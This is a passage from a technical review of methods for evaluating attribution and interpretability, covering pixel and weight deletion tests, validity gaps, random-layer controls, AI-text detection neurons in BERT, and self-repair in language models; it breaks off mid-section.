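Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be. An image classifier was right 76.68% of the time on ordinary photographs, but only 0.5% of the time when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New classifiers trained from scratch on images altered in the same way were right 63.53% of the time, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

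Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For each scoring method and each share of pixels to remove, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trained five new networks and measured their average accuracy. Plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates of relevance did much better.

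A useless ranking can also look good because the model fails in unfamiliar states. *ERASER*'s measures have this weakness, according to *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). The paper adds a detector to a classifier so that the classifier can respond differently when words are missing. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 without changing the classifier's performance on complete texts.

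Retraining has its own problems because it produces a different network from the one that ranked the pixels. The new network can compensate for a missing pixel if a neighbouring pixel holds the same information. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR's results. An alternative called ROAD needs less computation because it fills in missing pixels from their neighbours instead of retraining. Duan and colleagues found that ROAD was no more consistent than simple baselines across a wider range of networks and datasets.

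A small example from Hooker and colleagues shows that retraining also changes the question. They generated data with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10.

The task is to tell whether the signal z is positive. Only four entries of a are nonzero, so only four features contain the signal, but the noise η affects all 16. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and deleted the 12 features without signal first, and accuracy soon fell. When they retrained the model after each deletion, accuracy stayed high until they began to delete the four features with signal.

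They treat the early drop as an error in the test without retraining, but the formula suggests that the original model probably did rely on the 12 features that contain only noise. Those features help estimate the noise so that it can be subtracted from the others. A retrained model can learn to do this using just the four features that remain. The original model needed the 12 features even though they held no information about the answer, like the plastic adapter in the record-player example. We can therefore delete features without retraining to find what this particular model depends on, and retrain to find where the information is available.

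Retraining shows less about deleted weights than about deleted pixels. When Hooker and colleagues delete a pixel, they delete it from the training images too, so a new network can recover its information only from other pixels. Deleting a weight leaves the training text intact, so a retrained model can learn the lost behaviour again in the remaining weights. A full recovery would show that those weights can learn the behaviour, but not that the deleted weights had played no part in it. How quickly a model relearns is a separate kind of evidence.

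### Four replies to the objection

Eswar and colleagues don't retrain their models. They argue that four features of their design keep unfamiliar states from explaining the results.

#### Subtracting one order from the other

Removal from the top and from the bottom deletes the same number of rows, so Eswar and colleagues argue that any general shock from deletion cancels out in the validity gap. This would be true if the shock added a fixed amount to both perplexities. But perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a shock that adds a fixed amount to the loss *multiplies* the perplexity. Let L₀ be the intact model's loss, s the shared shock, and t and b the damage specific to the top and bottom rows. Then

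difference in loss = (L₀ + s + t) − (L₀ + s + b) = t − b

validity gap = exp(L₀ + s) × (exp(t) − exp(b)).

The shock cancels in the difference in loss but not in the validity gap. Suppose removing the top-ranked weights raises the model's perplexity from 10 to 40, and removing the bottom-ranked weights raises it from 10 to 20. The gap is 40 − 20 = 20. If a shared shock multiplies both results by 100, the gap becomes 4,000 − 2,000 = 2,000, although the ranking is no better. The ratio of the two perplexities stays at 2, so it would be a safer measure.

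Even the ratio assumes that the shock and the specific damage add together in the loss, and there is little reason to expect this near collapse. A model that no longer uses the text to predict the next token has little information left to lose, and further increases in perplexity mostly reflect its confidence in wrong tokens.

The spoofing damage from zeroing may also differ between the two sets of rows. If it were equal for every component, it wouldn't affect their order of importance. In Li and Janson's experiment, the order under zeroing had a correlation of only 0.590 with the order under counterfactual replacement, while the order under replacement with the optimal constant had a correlation of 0.907. This suggests that the extra damage from zeroing varies considerably between components.

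#### Comparing with random rows

Eswar and colleagues report that random rankings produce gaps that are near zero or negative, and conclude that deletion alone doesn't create the asymmetry. In raw perplexity, some of the random gaps are far from zero, at about −117,000 on Llama-3.1-8B and −3 billion on Gemma-3-12B. Ratios are clearer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the top-to-bottom ratio was 0.85 for random rows and about 10,000 for LRP, so chance is very unlikely to explain LRP's result.

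However, the random baseline can't rule out that the rows LRP ranks highest are simply the ones whose removal puts the model in the most unfamiliar state. The top and bottom of a random ranking are both random samples of rows, so removing either should do about the same damage, however unfamiliar the resulting state is.

Random deletion can also do a different kind of damage from targeted deletion. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that masking random pixels hurt an image classifier faster than masking the pixels ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a heatmap method. They reject the conclusion that random scores explain the classifier better. One possible reason for the result is that random masking scatters damage over the image, while Grad-CAM tends to highlight connected regions. A fair control has to match the pattern of the deletion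 as well as its size.

#### Matching the layers

For rows, the most obvious pattern for a random control to match is their distribution across layers. LRP and integrated gradients give the highest scores mainly to rows in early and middle layers, while magnitude and Wanda favour later ones. A selector could therefore do well by choosing the right layers, even if it chose rows within them no better than chance. Eswar and colleagues check for this by removing random rows from the same layers, which they use as their control for specificity.

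They cite this control in reply to the objection because it worked for refusal, where random rows from the same layers produced far fewer refusals than the selected ones. They also ran it for general text prediction, with mixed results. The table shows the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B after removing the bottom 30% of rows in each ranking. The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6.

| Selector | Selected rows | Random rows, same layers |
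|---|---|---|
| LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |

The choice of rows clearly mattered for integrated gradients. With LRP, deleting random rows from the same layers did less damage than deleting the rows LRP ranked lowest. Deleting random rows from the whole model gave a perplexity of about 762,000, so LRP's advantage over them came from its choice of layers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern. Without the layer-matched control, LRP's result would look like evidence that it can identify unimportant rows within a layer.

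Two rows in the same layer can still have outputs of very different sizes, and zeroing the row with the larger output changes the model's internal state more. A stricter control would also match the rows' typical output size.

#### Checking what still works

In the refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues require an edited model to keep answering harmless requests and to predict text reasonably well. They argue that the new refusals therefore can't simply mean that the model is broken. This is a good reply to the objection, because an unfamiliar state readily explains why a model fails but not why it keeps working. The requirement doesn't rule out more limited damage, and some edited models became worse at mathematics.

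The same reasoning supports removal from the bottom. Deleting the 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's rows that the consensus selector ranked lowest raised perplexity only from 10.6 to 16.2. The remaining rows could still predict text fairly well, even if the deletion put the model in an unfamiliar state. This reasoning does not support removal from the top, because deleting even the top 5% raised perplexity to more than 3 million.

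## What it means when selectors show the same asymmetry

Eswar and colleagues ran the removal test on five models: Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. The number before the B is the model's approximate size in billions of weights. At 30% removal, they compared deleting the top-ranked rows with deleting the bottom-ranked rows for each of their six non-random selectors on each model. Deleting the top rows raised perplexity more in 28 of the 30 comparisons. Both exceptions used Wanda, on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B.

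The selectors show the same asymmetry even though they rank the rows very differently. On Llama-3.1-8B, integrated gradients and Wanda have a rank correlation of −0.58, so rows near the top of one ranking tend to be near the bottom of the other. Yet with either ranking, deleting from the top does more damage than deleting from the bottom. The table gives the model's perplexity after each deletion of 30%, compared with 10.6 for the intact model.

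| Selector | Bottom deleted | Top deleted | Validity gap | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | −116,854 | −0.1 |
| Magnitude | 1.05 million | 2.03 million | 976,135 | 0.3 |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 615,995 | 0.4 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 790,875 | 0.8 |
| LRP | 830 | 8.32 million | 8.32 million | 4.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1.40 million | 1.40 million | 4.2 |
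| Consensus | 66 | 1.54 million | 1.54 million | 4.4 |

The validity gap subtracts one perplexity from the other, while the last column uses their ratio:

log ratio = log₁₀(top-first perplexity / bottom-first perplexity).

A log ratio of 1 means that deleting the top rows left perplexity ten times as high as deleting the bottom rows.

### What subtraction hides

Deleting the bottom 30% of magnitude's ranking destroyed the model, while doing the same with integrated gradients left it with some ability to predict text. The validity gap barely reflects this difference because the top-first perplexities are so large. By that measure, magnitude looks about 70% as good as integrated gradients. If the bottom-first perplexity for integrated gradients had been 9,800 instead of 98, the gap would have shrunk by only 0.7%, while the log ratio would have fallen from 4.2 to 2.2.

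The attribution selectors also rank differently by subtraction than by log ratio. LRP's validity gap is almost six times that of integrated gradients, although its bottom-first perplexity is more than eight times as high. By log ratio, LRP ranks last of the three.

Small log ratios may be due to chance. Eswar and colleagues report six separate random deletions of 30% for Llama-3.2-1B, with perplexities from 231,310 to 707,057. That range is a factor of three, or 0.5 on the log scale. If the noise is similar on Llama-3.1-8B, the log ratios of 0.3 for magnitude and 0.4 for Wanda are too small to count as evidence.

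The asymmetry for magnitude also depends on the share of rows removed. At 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, deleting the rows ranked lowest by magnitude damaged Llama-3.1-8B more than deleting those ranked highest. At 10%, perplexity was 2.19 million after deleting the bottom rows and 185,000 after deleting the top rows. The expected asymmetry, with more damage from deleting the top rows, appeared only at 25%.

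### The two ends of a ranking

At 5% removal, the two orders separate the selectors in very different ways. These are the perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Selector | Bottom 5% deleted | Top 5% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 101 |
| Magnitude | 91,800 | 21,800 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 38,100 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 715,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 653,000 |
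| Consensus | 12.6 | 3.26 million |

Mean activation does as well as integrated gradients when the test is deleting the top-ranked rows, but far worse when the test is deleting the bottom-ranked ones. Deleting the 5% of rows with the lowest mean activation multiplied the model's perplexity by almost 400, while deleting the bottom 5% under integrated gradients raised it by about a quarter.

It is unsurprising that removing the top-ranked rows does damage, because mean activation ranks the rows with the largest outputs highest. But a row with a small output can still be vital if later layers are very sensitive to it.

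The test is noisy at this share. The two random results, 101 and 5,647, differ by a factor of 56, even though each is a perplexity averaged over three random rankings. A single ranking that puts a few vital rows among those deleted can dominate such an average. Mean activation's 4,175 lies between the two, so its bottom rows were no safer to delete than random ones. Integrated gradients' 13.3 is well below both random results.

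A ranking can also pass the test more easily from the top than from the bottom. Suppose a model has 100 critical rows, and losing any one of them ruins it. Removing the top 5% of the ranking does severe damage if those rows include even one critical row, while removing the bottom 5% is safe only if those rows include none. A random ranking has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of passing from the top and a 0.6% chance of passing from the bottom. Damage from removing the top rows therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with the damage from removing random rows.

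Even the best selectors do not find 30% of rows that the model can spare. Eswar and colleagues also measured average accuracy on eight standard tasks, again for Llama-3.1-8B and deletion from the bottom:

| Selector | 10% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.3% | 31.6% |
| LRP | 32.5% | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 58.4% | 38.3% |
| Consensus | 58.0% | 39.2% |

The intact model scored 67.1%, and badly damaged models score about 28 to 30%. At 30% removal, LRP had no accuracy advantage over random rows, although its perplexity was far lower (830 compared with 762,286). On a task that involves guessing the last word of a passage, the intact model was right 76.6% of the time. This fell to 58.6% after removing the bottom 10% under integrated gradients, and to 5.6% after removing the bottom 30%. Gemma-3-12B held up better, with average accuracy falling from 69.2% to 50.3% after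 removing the consensus selector's bottom 30%.

### Stable rankings can be wrong

A check that takes less computation is to compute a selector's ranking from two samples of text and see how much it changes. Eswar and colleagues compared rankings from eight passages with rankings from all 128. Each ranking was used to choose 30% of the rows for deletion, and the third column below gives the share of those rows that were the same under both rankings. The share expected by chance is 30%.

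| Selector | Rank correlation | Rows in common | Perplexity, bottom 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 99% | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 97% | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 86% | 98 |
| Consensus | 0.945 | 84% | 66 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 78% | 830 |

Deleting the lowest-ranked weights did by far the most damage when the ranking came from one of the two most stable selectors. Qwen3-8B shows the same pattern. Wanda's rank correlation there was 0.9997, but deleting the 30% of weights it ranked lowest left perplexity at 19.5 million, twice the perplexity after deleting the 30% it ranked highest.

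Stability shows only that a ranking does not depend much on the sample. Ranking weights by magnitude uses no text, so the result would be perfectly stable, but so would an arbitrary ranking, such as one by serial number. Wanda's scores depend on the text through the typical size of each input, which apparently hardly varies between samples.

A ranking can also change without becoming much worse. When Eswar and colleagues scored the rows on general web text instead of Wikipedia, about a fifth of the rows in LRP's bottom 30% changed, and perplexity on Wikipedia after deleting that 30% fell from 830 to 732. For integrated gradients, about an eighth of the rows changed and perplexity rose from 98 to 206, still far below the figures for Wanda and mean activation. This may be because many rows are about equally dispensable, so small changes in their scores reorder them with little effect on the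 model.

These results support Eswar and colleagues' conclusion that stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid ranking, but they don't show that instability is a good sign. The contrast is between the two families that the five selectors belong to. Among the attribution selectors, integrated gradients is more stable than LRP and also does less damage when its lowest-ranked weights are removed.

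### Perplexities worse than guessing

A model that guesses uniformly has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is 128,000 for the Llama models (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024), 151,669 for Qwen3-8B (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025) and about 262,000 for Gemma-3-12B (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). Above these values, a model predicts worse on average than uniform guessing, and differences in perplexity only rank how severe the collapse is.

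All seven top-first perplexities for Llama-3.1-8B at 30% are above 128,000, and so are four of the bottom-first ones. The asymmetries for magnitude, Wanda and mean activation therefore compare one useless model with another. If we cap perplexity at 128,000, the log ratios for these three selectors fall to 0, while those for LRP, integrated gradients and the consensus are 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3. The cap is crude, because a model can be very wrong about some tokens and still predict others well, but it keeps the comparison from depending on how far a perplexity exceeds 128,000.

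On Qwen3-8B, top-first perplexity under LRP actually falls as more rows are deleted:

| Top rows deleted | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.29 billion |
| 10% | 287 million |
| 30% | 37.4 million |
| 40% | 2.31 million |
| 50% | 171,000 |
| 55% to 90% | 151,000 to 152,000 |

The final perplexity is almost exactly the size of the vocabulary, so after that many deletions the model apparently no longer favours any token over another. The less damaged versions assigned high probability to wrong tokens. The top 50% of rows includes the top 5%, and any set that contains a necessary set is also necessary, so a higher perplexity can't mean that the deleted rows were more necessary.

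The same problem explains why LRP sometimes appears worse than chance at 30% removal, since by then random deletion has destroyed the models too. Removing the 30% of rows that LRP ranked highest left Llama-3.2-3B with a perplexity of 126,315, compared with 149,592 for random rows. On Gemma-3-12B the figures were 2.40 million and 148 million. At 5%, however, LRP did far more damage than random deletion, with perplexities of 259,000 compared with 882 on Llama-3.2-3B and about 600 trillion compared with 44 on Gemma-3-12B, so it did rank damaging rows highly on these models.

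Comparisons between selectors are just as unreliable in this range. On Llama-3.2-3B, integrated gradients did more top-first damage than LRP at 30%, with a perplexity of 852,000 compared with 126,000. But LRP did more damage at 25% (713,000 compared with 449,000) and at 35% (1.39 million compared with 399,000). The result at 30% therefore looks like noise, though Eswar and colleagues call it an early sign that the best method depends on the architecture.

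A better top-first test would delete far fewer rows. The smallest share in the experiment, 5%, is about 69,000 rows of Llama-3.1-8B, and deleting them raised perplexity above 128,000 for mean activation and all three attribution selectors. A much smaller set of those rows may have caused the damage, since Datta and colleagues made Llama-3.2-3B collapse by deleting only about 1,500 individual weights. Deleting 0.01% of the rows (138) and then 0.1% (1,376) would show how concentrated the damage is. Without such a test, the top-first results are weak evidence for localisation.

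### The right rows or the right layers

Random rows from the same layers are a stricter control. At 30% removal from the top, the perplexities were:

| Selector and model | Selected rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.32 million | 494,000 |
| Integrated gradients, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.40 million | 481,000 |
| LRP, Qwen3-8B | 37.4 million | 35.3 million |
| Integrated gradients, Qwen3-8B | 26.8 million | 26.4 million |

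On Qwen3-8B, deleting the selected rows gave a perplexity only 6% higher than the control for LRP and 2% higher for integrated gradients. Once the layers were fixed, the choice of rows made almost no difference. The differences on Llama-3.1-8B are larger, but every figure in the table exceeds the vocabulary size. The control can't show whether either selector finds the most important rows within a layer, because any deletion of this size from these layers destroys the model. Deleting 5% or less would make the control more informative, but Eswar and colleagues report it only at 30%.

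The comparison with random rows is much more informative when the lowest-ranked rows are removed, because the models still function to some extent. On Qwen3-8B, removing the rows that integrated gradients ranked lowest left perplexity at 229, compared with 3,239 for random rows from the same layers. That is a factor of 14, close to the factor of 13 on Llama-3.1-8B. LRP did slightly worse than its control, at 724 compared with 649. The best evidence that a selector can tell rows apart within a layer therefore comes from identifying rows a model can do without rather than rows it needs.

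### When the cheap selectors win

Attribution does not always win from the bottom. On Gemma-3-12B, the simpler selectors did better at low shares:

| Selector | Bottom 5% deleted | Bottom 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| Mean activation | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| LRP | 26.1 | 36.3 |
| Consensus | 30.2 | 46.1 |
| Random | 34.5 | 204 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 57.1 |

The intact model also has a perplexity of 19.0, so deleting about 350,000 rows chosen by Wanda or mean activation did not measurably change it. Average accuracy on the eight tasks also stayed at 69.2% with those two methods, but fell to 65.2% with integrated gradients. At 5%, integrated gradients did worse than random selection.

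Eswar and colleagues take this to confirm that the two simpler selectors correctly identify unimportant rows at this end of their rankings. But the result may only reflect rows that the model doesn't use for text. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the 12B model includes an image encoder with 417 million weights, which is unused when the input is only text. If the experiment included the encoder's rows, Wanda and mean activation would give them the lowest possible score, zero, and delete them first. Attribution scores can be negative, depending on how the experimenter handles the sign, and rows with negative scores would then rank below the unused ones.

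The matrix counts are consistent with this explanation. Eswar and colleagues count seven matrices per block in each of the other four models. For Gemma-3-12B, they list 38 blocks and 499 matrices, although seven per block would give only 266. Some of the extra matrices could belong to the encoder. In that case, the early success of Wanda and mean activation would show only that they can detect rows that the text never reaches. Both had failed by 15%, where even mean activation, the better of the two, had a perplexity of 680.

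Eswar and colleagues list 32 blocks for Qwen3-8B, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 36 layers. Either their list is wrong or the experiment left four layers untouched.

### Agreement between selectors

The consensus selector is based on the idea that a row may be safer to delete if two selectors both rank it low. It had the lowest bottom-first perplexity at 30% on four of the five models and was about level with integrated gradients on Gemma-3-12B. However, LRP and integrated gradients are not independent, because both trace the same model's predictions on the same 128 passages. Their rankings have a correlation of 0.65 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Qwen3-8B.

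To test whether averaging alone explains the improvement, Eswar and colleagues shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients at random and averaged them with LRP's. These are the perplexities after deleting the bottom 30%:

| Ranking | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LRP alone | 830 | 724 |
| LRP averaged with shuffled ranks | 119 | 276 |
| Real consensus | 66 | 187 |
| Integrated gradients alone | 98 | 229 |

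They conclude that averaging is not the source of the advantage, because the shuffled version did worse than the real consensus. But on a log scale, mixing LRP with noise produced about three-quarters of the consensus's improvement over LRP on Llama-3.1-8B and about 70% on Qwen3-8B, so most of the improvement required no information from integrated gradients. LRP may rank some vital rows at the very bottom, and the noise may move some of them high enough to avoid removal.

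Eswar and colleagues also argue that the rows on which the two methods disagree carry a stronger causal signal than those on which they agree. On Llama-3.1-8B, they used the rows that LRP selected and integrated gradients did not. Deleting from the bottom gave a perplexity of 28 and deleting from the top gave 3.32 million, compared with 66 and 1.54 million for the consensus rows.

This comparison is doubtful because the sets may differ in size. The two methods share about two-thirds of the rows in their bottom 30%, so the rows that only LRP selected make up roughly 10% of the model. Deleting 10% naturally does less damage than deleting 30%. When the consensus selector's bottom 10% was deleted, perplexity was 16, which is better than 28. Unless the experiment topped up the smaller set to 30%, the result doesn't show that rows the methods disagree on are safer to delete. The top-first figures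 don't show this either, because both are far above 128,000.

Deleting the rows that both methods put in their bottom 30% left Llama-3.1-8B at a perplexity of 10.7, almost the same as the intact model. The reported overlap implies that these rows are about 20% of the model, which would be a very good result for pruning but is hard to reconcile with the other results. Nearly all of the consensus selector's bottom 5% should be among these rows, yet deleting that 5% alone raised perplexity to 12.6. Either the deleted set was smaller than the overlap implies, or deleting more rows did less harm.

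### Whether the two orders should agree

Researchers who study image classifiers have argued about what it means when the two orders favour different methods. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) compared eight ways of scoring pixels on small photographs. They ranked the methods once by top-first removal and once by bottom-first removal, replacing the removed pixels with a fixed colour. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, or −0.01 when they retrained the classifier after removal. Of four versions of integrated gradients, one did worst under top-first removal and best under bottom-first removal.

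Rong and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the shape of the holes that deletion leaves. If a scoring method highlights the outline of an object, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a hole with the same outline, which can reveal what the object was. To measure this effect, they trained a classifier only on maps of which pixels a method had selected. It was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. They then used their ROAD method, which fills the holes from the surrounding pixels to make them harder to see. The correlation between the two orders rose to 0.58, or 0.61 with retraining.

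Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, reply that some disagreement is unavoidable because features share information. In their example, one method selects pixels scattered across a photograph of a ship, while another selects every pixel in a few important areas.

| | Scattered pixels | Whole areas |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the selected pixels | neighbouring pixels still show the ship | the ship's outline is gone |
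| Delete all the other pixels | traces of ship, sea and sky remain | the whole sky is gone |

The method that selects whole areas does better when the most relevant features are removed first, and the scattered one does better when the least relevant are removed first, although neither method is wrong. Qin and colleagues therefore propose measuring the classifier's performance separately on the selected features alone, where it should be high, and on the remaining features, where it should be low. For selections of the same size, one method is better than another only if it is at least as good on both measures. If each method is better on one measure, they can't be ranked.

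The disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement "might not even be desirable", since one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. The correlation they report, about 0.6, is also low enough to allow conflicts like the one in the ship example.

The shape of the gaps can't explain the asymmetry for the rows of a language model. Each deletion removes the same rows for every text, so the pattern of missing rows gives no information about the next word. Shared information could well matter, because several rows may do the same work, but it doesn't explain mean activation's result at 5%. Deleting the bottom 5% leaves 95% of the rows, and redundancy among them should make the deletion less harmful. The model still collapsed, so mean activation had put rows that it needed at the bottom. The proposal to report two measures still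 applies, because subtracting one perplexity from the other hides this kind of failure.

### What each outcome supports

The tables in *Faithfulness to Refusal* describe higher top-first perplexity as "better necessity identification", while the main text makes "no claim of necessity or uniqueness". These are compatible if the tables refer only to the deleted set as a whole. The evidence that the whole set is necessary is strong at 5%. On all five models, deleting the top 5% under any of the three attribution selectors raised perplexity above the vocabulary size, while random deletions of the same size never raised it above about 15,000. The models can't predict text without the selected sets, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

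The label is misleading when it implies that more damage means more necessity. With LRP on Llama-3.2-1B, perplexity reached 1.2 million with 25% of rows removed and 104 billion with 30% removed. Eswar and colleagues call this the strongest identification of necessity in their data because of the second figure, but the model had already collapsed at 25%.

The table lists the four possible outcomes. The top of a ranking is "right" if deleting it does clearly more damage than deleting random rows, and the bottom is "right" if deleting it does clearly less. Random rows from the same layers are a better control, but the examples use random rows from the whole model because those results are available for every share of rows deleted.

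| Top | Bottom | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Integrated gradients, Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | The model needs the top set as a whole and can largely do without the bottom set. Individual top rows may still be unnecessary, and the result doesn't show what any of them store. |
| Right | Wrong | Mean activation, Llama-3.1-8B, 5% | The model needs the top set as a whole, but it also needs rows at the bottom. The ranking is unsafe for pruning, and a low score is no evidence that a row is unimportant. |
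| Wrong | Right | LRP, Gemma-3-12B, 30% | The bottom rows are safer to delete than random ones. The top result supports no claim of necessity: other rows may compensate, or the share may be so large that random deletion is just as destructive, as it was here. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wanda, Llama-3.2-3B, 30% | The ranking is no guide to deletion at this share. A smaller deletion could still reveal a difference. |

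## Sufficient but not necessary: when other components can take over

A small set of components can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary, because the rest of the model can produce it too. Deleting the set then has little effect on the behaviour, either because other components already held the same information or because they changed their outputs in response to the deletion.

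### Duplicate information in BERT

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human writing. BERT places a marker before each text, and each of its 12 layers represents that marker with 768 numbers, 9,216 in total. Blicharz and Grunwald call these numbers neurons, although they are values in the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. They left BERT unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the numbers, using 7,500 texts for each of six AI text generators. Humans wrote half of the texts.

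One classifier had a penalty that favours using few neurons. Over 15 training runs, it repeatedly selected the same neurons, 45 to 62 of them depending on the generator. A new classifier that used only these neurons was right 86.5 to 97.2% of the time, compared with 90.5 to 98.8% for one that used all 9,216.

Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the selected neurons' values with averages, without retraining, to test whether the full classifier needed those neurons. They also copied the neurons' values from runs on AI texts into runs on human texts and counted how often the verdict changed to "AI".

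| AI generator | Accuracy, all neurons | Drop, selected neurons averaged | Drop, random neurons averaged | Verdicts changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 0.03 points | 0.01 | 1.23% |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 0.11 | 0.00 | 3.13% |
| MPT-30B | 97.2% | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.52% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 97.1% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.73% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 98.6% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.07% |
| Cohere Command | 90.5% | 1.06 | 0.06 | 8.15% |

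They conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase", because thousands of other neurons carry much the same information. The evidence that it is hard to erase is convincing for five of the generators. The evidence that it is easy to inject is weaker. Transplanting the selected neurons changed the verdict 10 to 16 times as often as transplanting random ones, but more than 90% of verdicts stayed the same. The classifier trained on the selected neurons alone is better evidence that they hold the information.

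The choice of classifier also made the small drops likely. The full classifier had a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. If 100 neurons carry identical signals, a weight of 1 on a single neuron has a penalty of 1, while a weight of 0.01 on each gives the same output with a penalty of 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Training therefore spreads the weight out, so averaging out one neuron removes only 1% of the signal. A classifier that used only the selected neurons would fail without them.

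Blicharz and Grunwald suggest that the signal for Cohere Command is partly localised. They may be right, but the classifier was also least accurate on this generator's texts, so more of them were probably borderline cases in which a small change could change the classification. Averaging out random neurons also did the most damage on this generator.

No part of BERT could compensate for the loss in this experiment, because Blicharz and Grunwald changed the numbers after BERT had computed them. The information was already present in many places.

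### Self-repair

When researchers switch off a component while the model is running, later components can compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might have taught it to cope with losses. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads, using a million tokens of text for Pythia-1B. For many heads in later layers, self-repair restored only part of the lost effect.

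The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, which can complete the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help produce the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin between the model's scores for the two names. Deleting all three heads reduced this margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Deleting the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

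A relevance score computed on the intact model can miss such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as a component that does nothing. No score based on those quantities can then tell the two apart. They therefore score each head by how much its importance grows:

growth = effect of deleting the head after the name movers are gone − effect of deleting it from the intact model.

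This score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. To check whether any damage of similar size would expose the same heads, Gong and colleagues deleted other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth and in their effect on the output. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also deleted the name movers while keeping the outputs of the heads they had identified at their original values. The margin fell sharply, so much of the repair came from changes in those heads' outputs.

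Some apparent repair comes from weaker suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) traced 39% of the repair after the loss of the name movers to two heads that normally lower the score of a name the model is about to predict. Without the name movers, the model predicts the name less strongly, so these heads suppress it less. The backup heads instead raise the right name's score, because they attend to it more when the name movers' output is no longer there to reduce that attention.

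Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, also from Lexsi Labs, argue that one rule explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these core neurons, they changed the neurons' signal by degrees. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it is the signal of the opposite statement. The contribution of a later unit to the right verdict was roughly a straight line:

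contribution = own + γλ,

where γ is the unit's response to the core signal and "own" is what it contributes when that signal is gone. Of the 81 later units they tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. It was negative for 52 of them, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. A unit that switched on only after a failure would instead have shown a flat line followed by a rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

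A counterweight can make a component look less important than it is, even if it cannot replace that component. Suppose the core contributes 5 and a later unit has own = 0 and γ = −2. The total is 5 − 2 = 3 in the intact model and 0 without the core's signal. Deleting the core therefore lowers the total by 3 rather than 5, but the behaviour is still lost. If the later unit instead has own = 2 and γ = −2, it contributes 0 in the intact model and 2 after the core is deleted. It looks exactly like a dormant backup, although its rule has not changed. The counterweight and backup accounts are therefore compatible in some cases, and a unit's "own" term determines whether it can take over.

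The evidence for a straight line also covers only a narrow range. Ahmad and colleagues checked their fits at extra signal strengths that lay between the ones they had fitted, where other smooth curves would fit about as well. The response levelled off beyond λ = −1.

### Alternative connections in a circuit

The connections that feed a single component can also be redundant. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides these connections into three types of gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs and an OR gate needs only one, as in the toy wirings described earlier. An ADDER gate sums its inputs, so each contributes separately.

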